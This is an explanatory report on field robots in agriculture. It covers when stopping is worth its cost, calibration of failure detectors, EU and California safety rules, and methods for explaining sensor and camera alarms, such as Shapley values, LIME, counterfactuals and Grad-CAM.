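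Moraru and colleagues want users to be able to tell where the system succeeds and where it fails, which is close to calibrated trust. But the level of autonomy depends on the farmer's familiarity with the robot, which can mislead. Someone who got to know ARWAC in a dry spring may leave it at full autonomy in a wet autumn, when the blade is less accurate. A safer scheme would also lower the level automatically when conditions changed or a fault appeared. The three levels govern planning, so they do not specify what the robot should do if a wheel locks halfway down the field. Moraru and colleagues scheduled trials for spring 2023 and planned to evaluate the levels later, so the paper contains no evidence that the levels improve farmers' judgement.

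### When a stop is worth its cost

When the robot is within its limits and no safety rule applies, it still has many decisions to make, such as whether to push on through leaves that probably hide nothing. It can decide by comparing the downsides of each option.

Let p be the probability of a failure if the robot continues, F the cost of that failure and S the cost of stopping. Continuing costs p × F on average. If stopping fully prevents the failure, it costs S, whether or not the danger was real. The robot should therefore stop when p × F is greater than S, which means when

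p > S / F

Suppose a stop costs 4 euros in lost work and the operator's time, and a collision costs 200 euros in repairs and damaged plants. Stopping then costs less on average when the chance of collision is above a threshold of 4 / 200, or 2%. At a 10% chance, continuing costs 20 euros on average and stopping costs 4.

A threshold of 0.5 is right only if a stop costs half as much as a failure. At the invented price of 200 euros for a collision, a stop would have to cost 100 euros rather than 4. PAAD's alarm threshold is 0.5, although its score is not exactly the chance of a collision. If a robot treated the score as that chance, it would drive on at a 40% risk, accepting an average loss of 80 euros to avoid a 4-euro stop.

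Slowing down is a cheaper option. Suppose it costs 50 cents and prevents half of all collisions. The table shows the average cost of each response in euros.

| Chance of collision | Continue | Slow down | Stop | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.40 | 0.70 | 4.00 | Continue |
| 1% | 2.00 | 1.50 | 4.00 | Slow down |
| 3% | 6.00 | 3.50 | 4.00 | Slow down |
| 5% | 10.00 | 5.50 | 4.00 | Stop |
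| 50% | 100.00 | 50.50 | 4.00 | Stop |

The robot should now slow down above 0.5% and stop only above 3.5%. It could also wait a second for a leaf to move, which would cause little delay. Calling a person makes sense when less disruptive responses have not worked or when the decision needs knowledge the robot lacks.

The formula also assumes that a stop always works. If stopping prevents only a share e of failures, perhaps because the warning comes late, the threshold rises to S / (e × F). For a stop that works half the time, the threshold should be 4%. At 3%, stopping is then no longer worth 4 euros, even though the robot is no safer. An earlier warning would be a better remedy.

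The price of a stop can change which detector is better. In the weedy test field, PAAD missed one of eight failures and raised eight false alarms, while a rival network missed none and raised more than 40. At a fixed price of 4 euros per stop, PAAD's fifteen stops and one miss would have cost 260 euros if every stop for a real failure had prevented a collision. The rival would have been cheaper with fewer than 57 false alarms. But 48 stops in 550 metres is one every 19 seconds at the robot's usual speed, and an operator who has to respond that often can do nothing else. The fixed price does not account for the fiftieth stop of the morning costing more than the first.

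### When the probabilities are wrong

The cost rule requires probabilities that are calibrated at the low end of the scale. If developers train a detector on equal numbers of normal and failing examples, but only 7.7% of real situations end in failure, a raw output of about 20% corresponds to a real risk of 2%. If the developers forget to correct for this and set the threshold at a raw 2%, the robot stops at a real risk of about 0.17%. A stop at that risk costs 4 euros and prevents an average loss of 34 cents.

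The opposite error is more dangerous. If a detector estimates a 1% chance of collision in situations where the real rate is 5%, the robot continues at an average cost of 10 euros when stopping would have cost 4. Because the two rates differ by only four percentage points, the calibration error averaged over all predictions could be small even if the robot made the wrong decision in every one of these situations.

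Checking such low probabilities takes a lot of driving. If the real risk is 2%, a robot has about a 13% chance of getting through 100 such situations without a failure. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk is below 2% takes roughly 150 situations without a failure. Even then, the result may not apply to another field. Developers who lack this data can set the threshold lower and accept more stops, or narrow the operating limits.

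### Why people need a fixed rule

To apply the cost rule to people, someone would have to put a price on an injury, and even a very high price would not make the rule usable. If an injury were priced at 2 million euros, an invented figure, a 4-euro stop would be worthwhile whenever the risk of injury was above one in 500,000. Showing that the risk was lower than that would take about 1.5 million comparable situations without an injury, far more than the tests of these farm detectors provide. The costs also fall on different people, since the farm saves 4 euros when the robot keeps moving while the worker in the next row bears the risk.

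A fixed rule should therefore override the calculation. If a person is too close, the robot stops, regardless of any loss from stopping. It also stops if the sensors that detect people are blocked, because a covered camera can't show whether someone is in the row.

A fixed rule still involves a trade-off between risk and getting the work done, since a robot that had to avoid all risk could not operate. Somebody has to choose two metres over three and decide how certain the detector must be before it reports a person. But engineers make those choices in a risk assessment, where others can examine them, and the robot cannot change them when it is behind schedule.

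### Explaining the decision as well as the detection

If TerraSentia can only continue or stop, and it stops at a 3% chance of collision, a list of the sensor readings behind the 3% might be accurate but would not explain the stop. An operator would reasonably ask why the robot stopped when it had a 97% chance of getting through. A full explanation adds that the robot stops when the chance of collision is above 2%, because its settings treat a collision as fifty times as bad as a stop.

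The operator can then disagree with the threshold without doubting the detector. If someone has to drive half an hour to restart the robot, a stop may cost 20 euros, so the threshold was wrong and should be 10%. Without the threshold in the message, the operator might blame the detector, which was right, and start ignoring its alarms.

When a fixed rule stops the robot, the message should give the rule and the measured distance but leave out the costs, because including them may make the operator think that a busier day would justify driving on. When the robot stops at an operating limit, the message should identify the limit and indicate when conditions might allow the robot to continue.

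Research on explainable monitors is at an early stage. *Explainable runtime monitoring* describes a project within the EU-funded AEROSUB programme that aims to combine monitoring with explanations of failures and safe fallback actions. The description gives no results. It argues against using a second learned system to check the first, because that doubles the computing and adds another system that is hard to understand.

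### European law

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) will replace the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Until then the directive applies, and machines that manufacturers place on the market under it may stay there after the change. Tractors with EU vehicle approval fall largely under separate rules, so the new regulation matters most for purpose-built robots such as Thorvald.

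The regulation calls the person responsible for an autonomous mobile machine its supervisor. Where a remote supervisory function is relevant, it must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and position. It must also alert them to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or impending, that need their intervention. The supervisor may use the function only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. They may do so only when they can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are working. Read literally, the list of permitted actions does not include changing the seed rate or planting depth remotely, which Quint Pottinger does from his iPad in Kentucky.

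If the supervisory function is not active, the machine must not be able to operate. This may conflict with Hexagon's wish for machines that keep working when the mobile connection drops, depending on whether a lost connection counts as an inactive function. The clause does not specify this.

The regulation protects people much as the fixed rule does. An autonomous machine must either work in an enclosed, protected zone or detect nearby people, animals and obstacles, and it must do both if the risk assessment requires it. Its protective devices must stay fully effective or give a stop command. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions, and neither the machine nor its operator may change them in a way that could create a hazard. A farmer might therefore adjust the price assigned to a damaged plant, but not disable the rule about people. The instructions must describe the intended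 travel, working areas and danger zones, but these are only part of the operating limits.

The regulation requires a machine designed for varying levels of autonomy to tell operators, where relevant, "what it is going to do and why" in a form they can understand. This wording concerns planned actions, so it clearly covers a robot that is about to reverse, but less clearly one that stopped ten minutes ago.

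Such machines must also record data on the safety decisions of their software and keep it for a year. The data is kept only to show a national authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine complies. The clause does not give a technician the right to see the data to find out why a robot stopped. Safety functions that use machine learning with self-evolving behaviour face a stricter conformity assessment that involves an outside body.

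*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also removed machinery from the products to which those requirements apply directly. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including provisions on record-keeping, transparency and human oversight, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

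*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe, concludes that lawmakers meant to reorganise the obligations rather than remove them, but that the effect of the obligations will depend on what the Commission writes. The 2026 law also narrows the definition of a safety function, which includes a camera system for detecting people but not software that only optimises performance.

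### Standards and California's operator rule

The main international standard for these machines is ISO 18497. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2024) published a new edition in July 2024 to replace the 2018 version. Part 1 covers design principles and vocabulary, Part 2 covers systems that protect against obstacles, and Part 4 covers how to verify and validate the machines. Parts 1 and 2 also give guidance on what manufacturers should tell users about safe working practices and remaining risks. That guidance suits a manual better than a message about a particular stop.

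IEEE 7001-2021, a voluntary standard for autonomous systems in general, deals more directly with explanation. It sets testable levels of transparency for different groups, including users and accident investigators, and so addresses the farmer's needs separately from the investigator's. The EU's one-year record serves only the authorities.

California's workplace safety code requires self-propelled equipment moving under its own power to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls" (quoted in The Mendocino Voice, 2026). The operator may control the machine from elsewhere on it, but only within 10 feet of the controls, with a view of the path and anyone nearby, and at no more than 2 miles per hour. The code makes no exception for autonomous machines.

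Agri-Pulse reported that California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, allows driverless machines only when no workers are in the danger zone. The Mendocino Voice described six Thorvald robots treating vines near Hopland at night while a person in the field controlled them. Mendocino County's agricultural commissioner thinks this work complies with the rule if no employees are present, but Cal/OSHA has not confirmed that reading.

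The state's standards board rejected petitions from 2019 and 2021 to change the rule, then ordered an advisory committee in November 2024. According to Agri-Pulse, Cal/OSHA's chief, Debra Lee, recommended that the committee start with machines under 500 pounds and 20 horsepower that move no faster than 2 miles per hour. The Thorvald robots at Hopland weigh about 900 pounds, so they would not qualify. The board had given no formal notice of a new rule by 31 August 2026, and no change appears to have followed by early December.

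Michael Miiller, who represented winegrape growers on the committee, told The Mendocino Voice that labour unions wanted safety data from Californian farms, which nobody can collect while the rule bans the work that would produce it. Two worker organisations on the committee did not respond to the outlet's questions. Data from empty fields would not be enough, because they cannot show how reliably a robot stops for a person.

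## Explaining an alarm from sensor readings

When a wheel locks on a field robot, its motor draws more current and its speed sensor reads zero. Software can explain the resulting alarm by showing the rule that raised it, listing how far each reading was from its expected value, giving each reading's contribution to the alarm score, or stating what would have had to be different for the alarm to stay off. All of these explanations can be accurate, but some help the operator more than others. Some also need far more computing, which matters on a robot with only a small onboard computer and possibly no network connection in the field.

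### Rules and trees that people can read

An engineer might write this rule for a locked wheel:

if motor current > 8 amps and wheel speed < 0.02 metres per second for half a second, cut the power

The alarm goes off when the motor is pulling but the wheel is not turning, and this rule also serves as the explanation. The operator cannot tell from it whether the wheel has seized or a plant is holding it, but knows what to look for in the camera view.

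A fault tree, which covers more of the possible causes, is a diagram with an unwanted event at the top, such as an overheated motor, and the possible causes branching out below. An AND gate joins causes that must occur together. For example, the motor might overheat only if the wheel is stuck and the current cut-off fails. An OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient, such as a seized bearing or a jammed stem, either of which could make the wheel stick. Software can work down the tree, rule out the branches that the readings contradict, and show the operator the path that remains. *Knowledge-Augmented Explainable and Interpretable Learning for Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis* (2024) describes a similar system for road vehicles, which follows cause-and-effect links between components until it isolates the fault, then displays the path it took.

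*Coupling Machine Learning with Ontology for Robotics Applications* (2024) describes the parts of a Jackal, a small wheeled robot, and the relations between them in a form that software can reason with. The experimenters strapped a tyre-deflating device to the robot's front right wheel and sent it round a square course 1.6 metres on each side. A general reasoner inferred which parts may heat which others, and a separate set of rules inferred which ones do. A technician would want a message to distinguish the two, because a part that may be causing the heating is worth inspecting, while one that is causing it may need replacing.

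Software can also learn readable rules from data. A shallow decision tree, for example, reaches an answer through a few yes-or-no questions about the readings. De las Morenas, Moya-Fernández and López-Gómez (2023), in *The Edge Application of Machine Learning Techniques for Fault Diagnosis*, used one to detect broken rotor bars in electric motors from the current alone. They trained it on a public dataset and ran it on an Arduino, a cheap controller board, to diagnose a different motor. According to Zhang and colleagues, the tree took up 6,924 bytes of program space, against 40,294 for a support vector machine, a less readable type of classifier. But de las Morenas and colleagues warn that a small change in the data can produce a very different tree, so an operator might get a new explanation for a familiar fault after a software update.

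Ordinary decision trees test one reading at a time, but many faults appear only in the relation between readings. *Discovery of fully efficient fault indicators along a data-based diagnosis process* (Bezmaternykh, Travé-Massuyès and Chanthery, 2026) addresses this with DT4X+, which learns a formula for each branching point. It searches for formulas that are near zero when the machine is healthy and away from zero when it has a certain fault. On a robot, one such formula might be the commanded wheel speed minus the measured speed.

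DT4X+ also penalises formulas that send some cases of a fault down one branch and the rest down the other. If a share p of the cases goes left, the penalty for that fault is 4p(1 − p), which is 0 when all the cases stay together, 0.36 when they divide nine to one, and 1 when they divide evenly. The penalty helps with explanation because a formula that divides a fault's cases evenly gives no information about that fault.

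DT4X+ reached 99.8% accuracy on a system of two water tanks with 12 possible faults, and 99.5% on cyber-attacks against a steam superheater. On two simpler systems, it reached only 80% (adders and multipliers) and 85% (a logic circuit). Training for the tanks took almost three hours, compared with about half an hour for the earlier version, which had already reached 99.7%. Bezmaternykh and colleagues did not compare DT4X+ with a neural network, so their results show that a readable model can be very accurate on some machines, but not that it is as accurate as a less readable one.

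### Showing how far each reading is off

A detector that works with residuals can provide most of an explanation by listing the signals with the largest residuals. For the locked wheel, the message might be that the right wheel is 0.60 metres per second slower than commanded and its motor is drawing 6 amps more than expected. With an autoencoder, the software can list the signals that the autoencoder reconstructed least accurately.

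The software has to scale the residuals before ranking them. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approach for Improving Head-Mounted Fault Display Systems*, Bouzidi, Rajaoarisoa and Claeys (2024) report that a network's temperature predictions for a wind turbine missed by an average of 3.6 degrees for the generator's bearing and 1.2 degrees for the hydraulic oil. A residual of 4 degrees is therefore ordinary for the bearing but more than three times the average error for the oil, and a list in unscaled degrees would rank the two equally.

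Residuals require almost no extra computation. *XION* (2026), a study of anomalies in network traffic, notes that its scores for each signal are produced during detection, while Shapley values, described below, take an additional step. Residuals also keep the direction of the error, so the operator can see that the current is too high and the speed too low. Zhang and colleagues recommend storing the command, the response, the residual, the time and the threshold version together for a technician who arrives later. Without the version, the technician could not tell whether the same readings would raise an alarm today.

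A residual explains an alarm only if the residual triggered it. If a learned classifier stopped the robot, a list of residuals still describes the robot's condition, but the classifier may have reacted to something else.

### Shapley values and the locked wheel

For a detector that has neither rules nor residuals to show, developers often turn to feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the credit for the output. The most common kind uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its players. Here the inputs are the players and the alarm score is the winnings. The Shapley value of input i is

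φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

In this formula, n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every subset S of the inputs other than i, including the empty one. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the detector's average score when it receives the real readings for S and typical readings for the rest. The right-hand bracket is the change in this score when input i joins S. The left-hand bracket weights each change so that the sum is the average change over all the orders in which the inputs could join.

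Suppose a detector produces these invented scores for a locked wheel:

| Real readings that the detector receives | Alarm score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 |
| High motor current only | 0.15 |
| Zero wheel speed only | 0.15 |
| Both | 0.85 |

If the current joins before the speed, it raises the score from 0.05 to 0.15. If it joins after, it raises the score from 0.15 to 0.85. Each order has a weight of one half, so the current receives

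½ × (0.15 − 0.05) + ½ × (0.85 − 0.15) = 0.05 + 0.35 = 0.40

The wheel speed receives 0.40 by the same calculation. Together, the shares add up to the whole rise from 0.05 to 0.85. *ShaTS* (Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó, 2025) lists this among the properties that make the division fair. Another is that two inputs get equal shares if they contribute equally to every subset.

The division is fair but not much use to the operator, because the trouble is in the combination of readings. High current is normal when the wheel is turning on a hill, and zero speed is normal when the robot is parked and drawing low current. Each reading alone raises the score by 0.10, and having both adds a further 0.60. The operator can't see this from two equal bars on a screen, but can read it directly in the rule that the motor is pulling and the wheel is not turning.

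A bad detector could produce the same two bars. If it gave 0.85 for high current alone, for zero speed alone and for both together, it would raise an alarm whenever the robot climbed a hill or parked. Each reading's attribution would still be ½ × 0.80 + ½ × 0 = 0.40, so an operator who saw only the attributions could not distinguish this detector from the sensible one. Developers can calculate the effect of each pair of signals separately, but ten signals make 45 pairs, too many for an operator who has just received an alert on a phone.

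Shapley values also depend on the "typical readings" that stand in for the missing ones. Software usually draws these from a sample of recorded data. If it treats the signals as independent, it can combine readings that never occur together, such as full speed with all wheels stopped. The detector's score for such a case means little, but it still counts towards the average. Blum, Fang and Freytag (2025) found in *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization* that Shapley values can also point to a healthy sensor when signals depend on each other.

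Attribution is more helpful when each signal means something by itself. In an example from *Multi-Source Aero-Engine Fault Diagnosis Using Explainable Boosted Tree* (2026), a model diagnosed slight wear in an engine bearing, and the bearing's vibration and the amount of iron in the oil had the largest Shapley values. A mechanic would recognise both as signs of wear and could take another oil sample to check. In *A PI-Dual-STGCN Fault Diagnosis Model Based on the SHAP-LLM Joint Explanation Framework* (2026), the diagnosis of a chipped gear tooth was also based mostly on vibration signals, in this case from the gearbox shaft.

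Explaining an alarm does not necessarily identify its cause. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Accurate Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Maged, Haridy and Shen, 2024) uses the example of an overheating cutting machine. An attribution would point to temperature, but someone would still have to find out whether the thermostat, the coolant or a clogged nozzle caused the overheating.

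### Local surrogate models

Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations, or LIME, replaces the detector with a simpler model that is roughly right near the alarm in question. As Maged and colleagues describe it, the software makes many slightly altered copies of the readings, runs the detector on each, and gives more weight to the copies that are closest to the original. It then fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum of the inputs, to the detector's scores. The weight of an altered copy z is

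π(z) = exp(−d(x, z)² / σ²)

where x is the original set of readings, d is the distance between the two, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The coefficients of the simple model are the explanation.

The share assigned to each reading depends on σ. For the locked wheel, suppose the software switches each of the two readings between its alarm value and a normal one. If all four combinations have equal weight, the best-fitting weighted sum gives each reading 0.40, the same as the Shapley calculation. If each altered reading cuts a combination's weight to a quarter, each reading gets 0.58, and the two shares add up to 1.16 even though the score rose by only 0.80.

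The narrower setting shows something that the Shapley values did not. For the bad detector that reacts to either reading alone, it gives each reading only 0.16, because normalising one of them leaves the alarm on. An engineer who compared the two detectors would notice this, but an operator with one robot has no other score to compare with 0.58.

LIME explains a single alarm, while other methods describe a model's overall behaviour, and the two kinds of explanation can disagree. Maged and colleagues simulated 1,000 machine records with ten inputs and found notable differences between LIME's ranking of the inputs for one record and the ranking for the whole model. An operator deciding whether to restart the robot needs the explanation of the alarm that stopped it. The overall ranking is for the developer, who might learn from it that the detector hardly uses motor current.

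Kadripathi, Perrusquia and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Explainable AI into Two-Tier ML Models*, applied both LIME and Shapley values to fault detection in aircraft landing gear. Real faults in flight are rare and dangerous, so the team simulated 370 scenarios in 12 categories, including leaks, failed pumps, overheating and combinations of these, and added noise to the readings. They argue that the two methods alone don't give maintenance staff enough to act on, and that an explanation should also refer to known engineering limits and combine sensors whose readings change together into one indicator. For a field robot, that would mean reporting "right wheel not responding" instead of listing current, speed and temperature as separate contributions.

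### What would have had to be different

A counterfactual explanation states a change that would have led to a different decision. Suppose the robot stops when the score is above 0.5. According to the table, if the wheel had been turning normally, the score would have been 0.15 and the robot would not have stopped. It also would not have stopped if the motor current had been normal. Together, these two counterfactuals show that the alarm needed both abnormal readings, which the equal shares did not show. Neither counterfactual would be true for the bad detector.

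To find a counterfactual, software looks for the smallest change to the readings that reverses the decision:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) < 0.5

Here x contains the actual readings, x′ contains the altered ones, f is the detector's score, and d is a distance. To calculate d, the software has to put amps and metres per second on a common scale, for instance by dividing each reading by its normal variation. It can find the answer directly from the limits in a rule or decision tree, but with a neural network it has to try many altered readings.

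The smallest change in sensor readings that would have prevented an alarm is often a poor explanation for it. If the detector's score drops below 0.5 when the wheel turns at 0.03 metres per second, the software might report that the robot would have continued at that speed, which is true but useless. The software should instead use readings from normal driving for comparison and change related readings together, since a stuck wheel that came free would also draw less current. Explaining that the wheel is stuck is more useful to the operator because someone can test it by lifting the robot and turning the wheel by hand.

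Operators can also easily mistake a counterfactual for repair advice. Unplugging the current sensor might lower the score to 0.15 as well, but the motor would still burn out.

### How much computing an explanation takes

Exact Shapley values require a score for every subset of the inputs, and n inputs have 2ⁿ subsets. The locked-wheel example needs four scores. *An Explainable Deep Learning-Based Predictive Maintenance Solution for Air Compressor Condition Monitoring* (2025) uses between five and ten inputs for each component, which give 32 to 1,024 subsets. The classifier on the maize robot TerraSentia takes eight numbers, which give 256 subsets, but two of those numbers are learned summaries of the laser scan. To explain the alarm in terms of the scan itself, the software would have to start from 1,080 distances. The number of subsets would then have 326 digits, too many for any computer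 to score.

The most practical remedy is to group the distances into three inputs, one each for the left, ahead and the right. With two wheel speeds and two motor currents, that makes seven inputs and 128 subsets. The operator loses detail, since "the space ahead" could mean a stem or a wall of leaves, but few operators would want 1,080 separate scores.

Grouping can also make the explanation more accurate, as Franco de la Peña and colleagues found with data from a water treatment plant. Each input to their detector was ten seconds of readings from 44 sensors and actuators, 690 values in all. The usual approach calculates a Shapley value for each number, then adds them up by sensor. Their method, ShaTS, groups the numbers by sensor first and then calculates one Shapley value per group. The detector caught 21 of 28 attacks. ShaTS ranked the attacked component highest in 14 of those 21, and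 the usual approach did so in six.

The seven misses show that sending a technician straight to the top-ranked part can be a mistake. In one attack on valve MV303, ShaTS attributed most of the anomaly to another valve, MV301. It still identified the right stage of the plant, as it did in 19 of the 21 attacks. A message that named the stage and listed the likely valves would have been more useful than one that named a single valve. Similarly, it may be safer for a robot's fault message to name the right-hand drive than the right motor.

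Sampling reduces the work further by calculating the change for only some of the subsets. ShaTS used 880 subsets for its 44 groups, where an exact calculation would have needed more than 17 trillion. *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) calculates only two changes for each input, one from removing it from the full set of real readings and one from adding it to a set of typical readings, and takes their average. This average is the exact Shapley value when there are two inputs and an approximation when there are more. The table shows the seconds each method took to explain one simulated vibration recording, with neighbouring frequencies in groups of different sizes.

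| Number of groups | Shapley values by sampling | SHEP |
|---|---|---|
| 335 | 61.26 | 11.55 |
| 84 | 17.71 | 1.58 |
| 22 | 18.17 | 0.38 |

Chen and colleagues do not name the computer, so the ratios between running times are more informative than the times in seconds. With 22 groups, SHEP was almost 50 times as fast. On real data from bearings and a gearbox, its results mostly had a similarity above 0.8 to the sampled Shapley values, where 1 means the same pattern. But with only 22 groups, each group was larger, and the signs of one fault merged with the missing signs of another.

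Some shortcuts depend on the type of model. TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to calculate exact Shapley values without going through every subset of inputs, even for models that combine hundreds of trees. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), which measures TreeSHAP's computing time for models with 39 inputs, cautions against judging its speed by the ratio of explanation time to prediction time. If a prediction takes 20 microseconds and an explanation takes 2 milliseconds, the ratio is 100, but nobody would notice the delay. FastSHAP trains a second network in advance to estimate the Shapley values. Most of the computation then happens in the workshop rather than in the field, but somebody has to check the second network for errors too.

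Scores simpler than Shapley values may be enough to locate a faulty sensor. Fang and Blum (2026) proved in *Statistical Analysis of using the Shapley Value for Sensor Anomaly Localization* that when sensors are independent and the classifier is ideal, Shapley values locate a faulty sensor no better than a score calculated from that sensor alone.

Few measurements exist for the kind of computer that a small robot might carry. *Real-World Deployment and Performance Characterisation of Fog-Based Deep Learning* (Taguta, Nturambirwe and Nyirenda, 2026) reports one from an apple cold store in South Africa. A Raspberry Pi 4, a computer the size of a bank card, ran a neural network that predicted the temperature five minutes ahead. Each prediction took 228 milliseconds. The Pi calculated Shapley values only when the predicted temperature was outside the permitted range, which added about 195 milliseconds.

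A field robot could also explain only its alarms. It has to brake before anyone can read a message, so it can work out the explanation while stopping. A network that also takes camera images has many more inputs than the one in the cold store, and would probably need longer or coarser groups.

### Readable models or explanations afterwards

Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case against explaining black-box models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argued that an explanation that matched a model perfectly would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and its user does not know which. Rudin also disputed the assumption that readable models are less accurate, arguing that when the inputs are meaningful quantities, a careful developer can often build a readable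 model that performs about as well.

The locked wheel supports the argument for using an interpretable model instead of explaining a learned one afterwards. Current and speed are meaningful quantities, and one rule relating them captures the fault. Shapley values for a learned detector would leave out the logic in that rule. A developer who trained a network for this fault and then added an attribution method would do more work and get a worse explanation.

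Defenders of after-the-fact explanation reply that many machines are not like this. *Fault Detection of Cyber-Physical Systems Using a Transfer Learning Method* (2025) argues that growing volumes of sensor data require more sophisticated models, and that attribution makes these models usable for important decisions. Chen and colleagues add that designing a network to be readable restricts its structure and may make its diagnoses worse, while explaining it afterwards does not affect its performance. According to the review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Rotating Machinery Fault Diagnosis* (2026), engineers can also use attribution, without involving operators, to check whether a model has learned signs that fit the physics of the fault.

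The tests in maize partly support this reply. The readable rule about blocked laser readings missed most of the failures that the learned detector PAAD caught, and it raised many more false alarms. The rule may have failed because no single laser distance means much. But it was also very simple, and a decision tree that used row width, wheel slip and the space ahead might have done better.

The choice of detector depends largely on the inputs. Faults in the robot mostly show up in a few named quantities with units, so a developer should need a strong reason to use anything other than rules, residuals or a shallow tree for them. A learned detector with grouped attributions is easier to justify for problems in the crop row, which show up in scans and images. Where both kinds of detector are possible, developers can train them on the same recordings and compare the consequences of their misses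 and false alarms.

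## Explaining camera-based decisions and putting reasons into words

To explain a decision based on a camera picture, software has to point to an area of the picture, show other pictures for comparison, or describe the scene in words. It cannot just list readings, as it can for a locked wheel, because a single pixel means nothing to an operator.

Suppose a small maize robot stops in a patch of low weeds because its camera network estimated the probability of a blocked row at 0.81, although the robot could have driven over the weeds. Such mistakes are likely in practice. *Vision-Based Autonomous Navigation System Development for Agri-Robots* (de Silva, 2025) lists changing weed density among the difficulties for cameras in arable fields, along with light, growth stage and irregular rows.

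### How Grad-CAM works

A saliency map highlights the areas of a picture that contributed to a network's output. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) presents a widely used method for making these maps. The method works on convolutional networks, which pass many small filters over the picture. Each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that are high where the filter responds strongly. In the maize robot's network, one filter might respond to leafy texture and another to bare soil.

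Grad-CAM calculates how much the score for "blocked row" would change if the value in each cell of a feature map rose slightly. This rate of change is the gradient. Its average over all the cells is the weight of that feature map:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Here y is the score before the network turns it into a probability, Aₖ(i, j) is the value of feature map k in row i and column j, and Z is the number of cells. The software then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds them up cell by cell, and replaces negative totals with zero:

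L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

Suppose the leaf filter has a weight of 0.5 and the soil filter −0.3. In a cell over the weeds, the filters give 4 and 1, so the total is 0.5 × 4 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.7. In a cell over bare ground, they give 1 and 5, so the total is −1.0, which the software sets to zero. The software then stretches the grid over the picture and colours the weeds red and the bare ground blue. For VGG, one of the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid is 14 by 14, so each cell covers a fourteenth of the picture's width and height.

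The method is fast because it needs only one forward run of the network and part of a backward run. A simpler method covers one patch of the picture at a time and records how far the score falls, but it needs 196 runs to produce an equally fine grid. In *End-to-end Learning for Autonomous Crop Row-following*, Bakken, Moore and From (2019) ran a VGG network on a farm robot's laptop at nine pictures per second. At that speed, 196 runs would take about 22 seconds.

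### What the map leaves out

In the weedy row, the operator could see from the map that the network responded to the weeds and not to glare or a shadow, but not why the weeds raised the score. The network may have learned that anything green in the lane is an obstacle, in which case the robot will stop at every weedy patch. The same red area could also appear if these particular weeds resemble a fallen maize plant, in which case the robot may not stop like this again for days.

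Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their map locates a cat in a picture, but it is too coarse to show why the network chose "tiger cat". They combined it with a finer method that highlights the stripes and pointed ears. In the weed images, the combination might highlight the edges of leaves, but the operator would still have to guess what about them mattered.

Replacing negative totals with zero also hides evidence against the decision. The bare ground lowered the score for "blocked row", but on the map it looks the same as an area that had no effect. A second map for "clear row" would show this evidence. If the detector also uses lidar and the planned path, as PAAD does, a map of the camera picture leaves out what those inputs contributed.

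### Similar cases and unfamiliar areas

An example-based explanation shows earlier pictures that resemble the current one. The network computes a set of numbers for each picture, and software can choose the stored pictures whose numbers are closest to those of the current picture. For the weedy row, it might show pictures from three earlier stops at fallen plants. If all three show thick stems and the new picture shows none, the operator has a reason to doubt the alarm. The operator needs to know only about maize to make this comparison.

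The choice of examples can bias this comparison. If the software shows only pictures with the label it has just assigned, they will tend to support the alarm. Adding the most similar pictures labelled "clear row" would make the comparison fairer. Examples also don't show what makes the pictures similar, which could be the plants or just the evening light.

A map of reconstruction error shows what is unfamiliar. Developers train an autoencoder on pictures of normal rows, and the software then compares each new picture, x, with the rebuilt version, x̂:

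e(i, j) = |x(i, j) − x̂(i, j)|

If the detector bases its alarm on these errors, the map shows the quantity that triggered the alarm, much as a list of residuals does for a wheel. But weeds, glare and a drop of water on the lens can all produce high errors, and the map does not show whether the cause is harmless or dangerous.

Rashid (2026), in *Improving Trust in Safety-Critical AI Systems*, used this approach for industrial inspection, training networks only on pictures without defects. He compared the areas that explanations highlighted with the actual defects to look for alarms that a detector had raised for the wrong reasons. A developer could do the same with recorded stops in maize, but would first need someone to outline the real obstacle in each picture.

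### Making a farm robot's steering visible

Between 2017 and 2021, the Norwegian research institute SINTEF and the Norwegian University of Life Sciences (NMBU) worked on camera guidance for the Thorvald robot. SINTEF's *Deep learning for visual guidance of autonomous agri-robots* summarises the work, which concerned steering rather than fault detection. Operators face a similar problem, though, because a robot that misreads the row will drive into it.

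Bakken, Moore and From began with a network that classified a picture as "left", "straight" or "right". They filmed 3 kilometres of rows in five strawberry polytunnels through a 190-degree lens, then cut out views facing straight ahead and 27 degrees to either side. The direction of each view determined its label, so nobody had to label pictures by hand. After training in several tunnels, the network was right in 99.5% of pictures from a tunnel at another location and in another season. On forest trails it was right in 48.1%, compared with the third expected from guessing. Training the network on trails before tunnels raised its accuracy on trails to 78.6% and lowered its accuracy in the tunnel by less than two percentage points.

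The network was highly accurate, but it output only a direction, and SINTEF describes it as hard to debug or adjust. According to the abstract of a doctoral thesis from the project, *Explainable and data-efficient learning for visual guidance of autonomous agri-robots* (2021), this difficulty led to a more explainable network and a new visualisation method.

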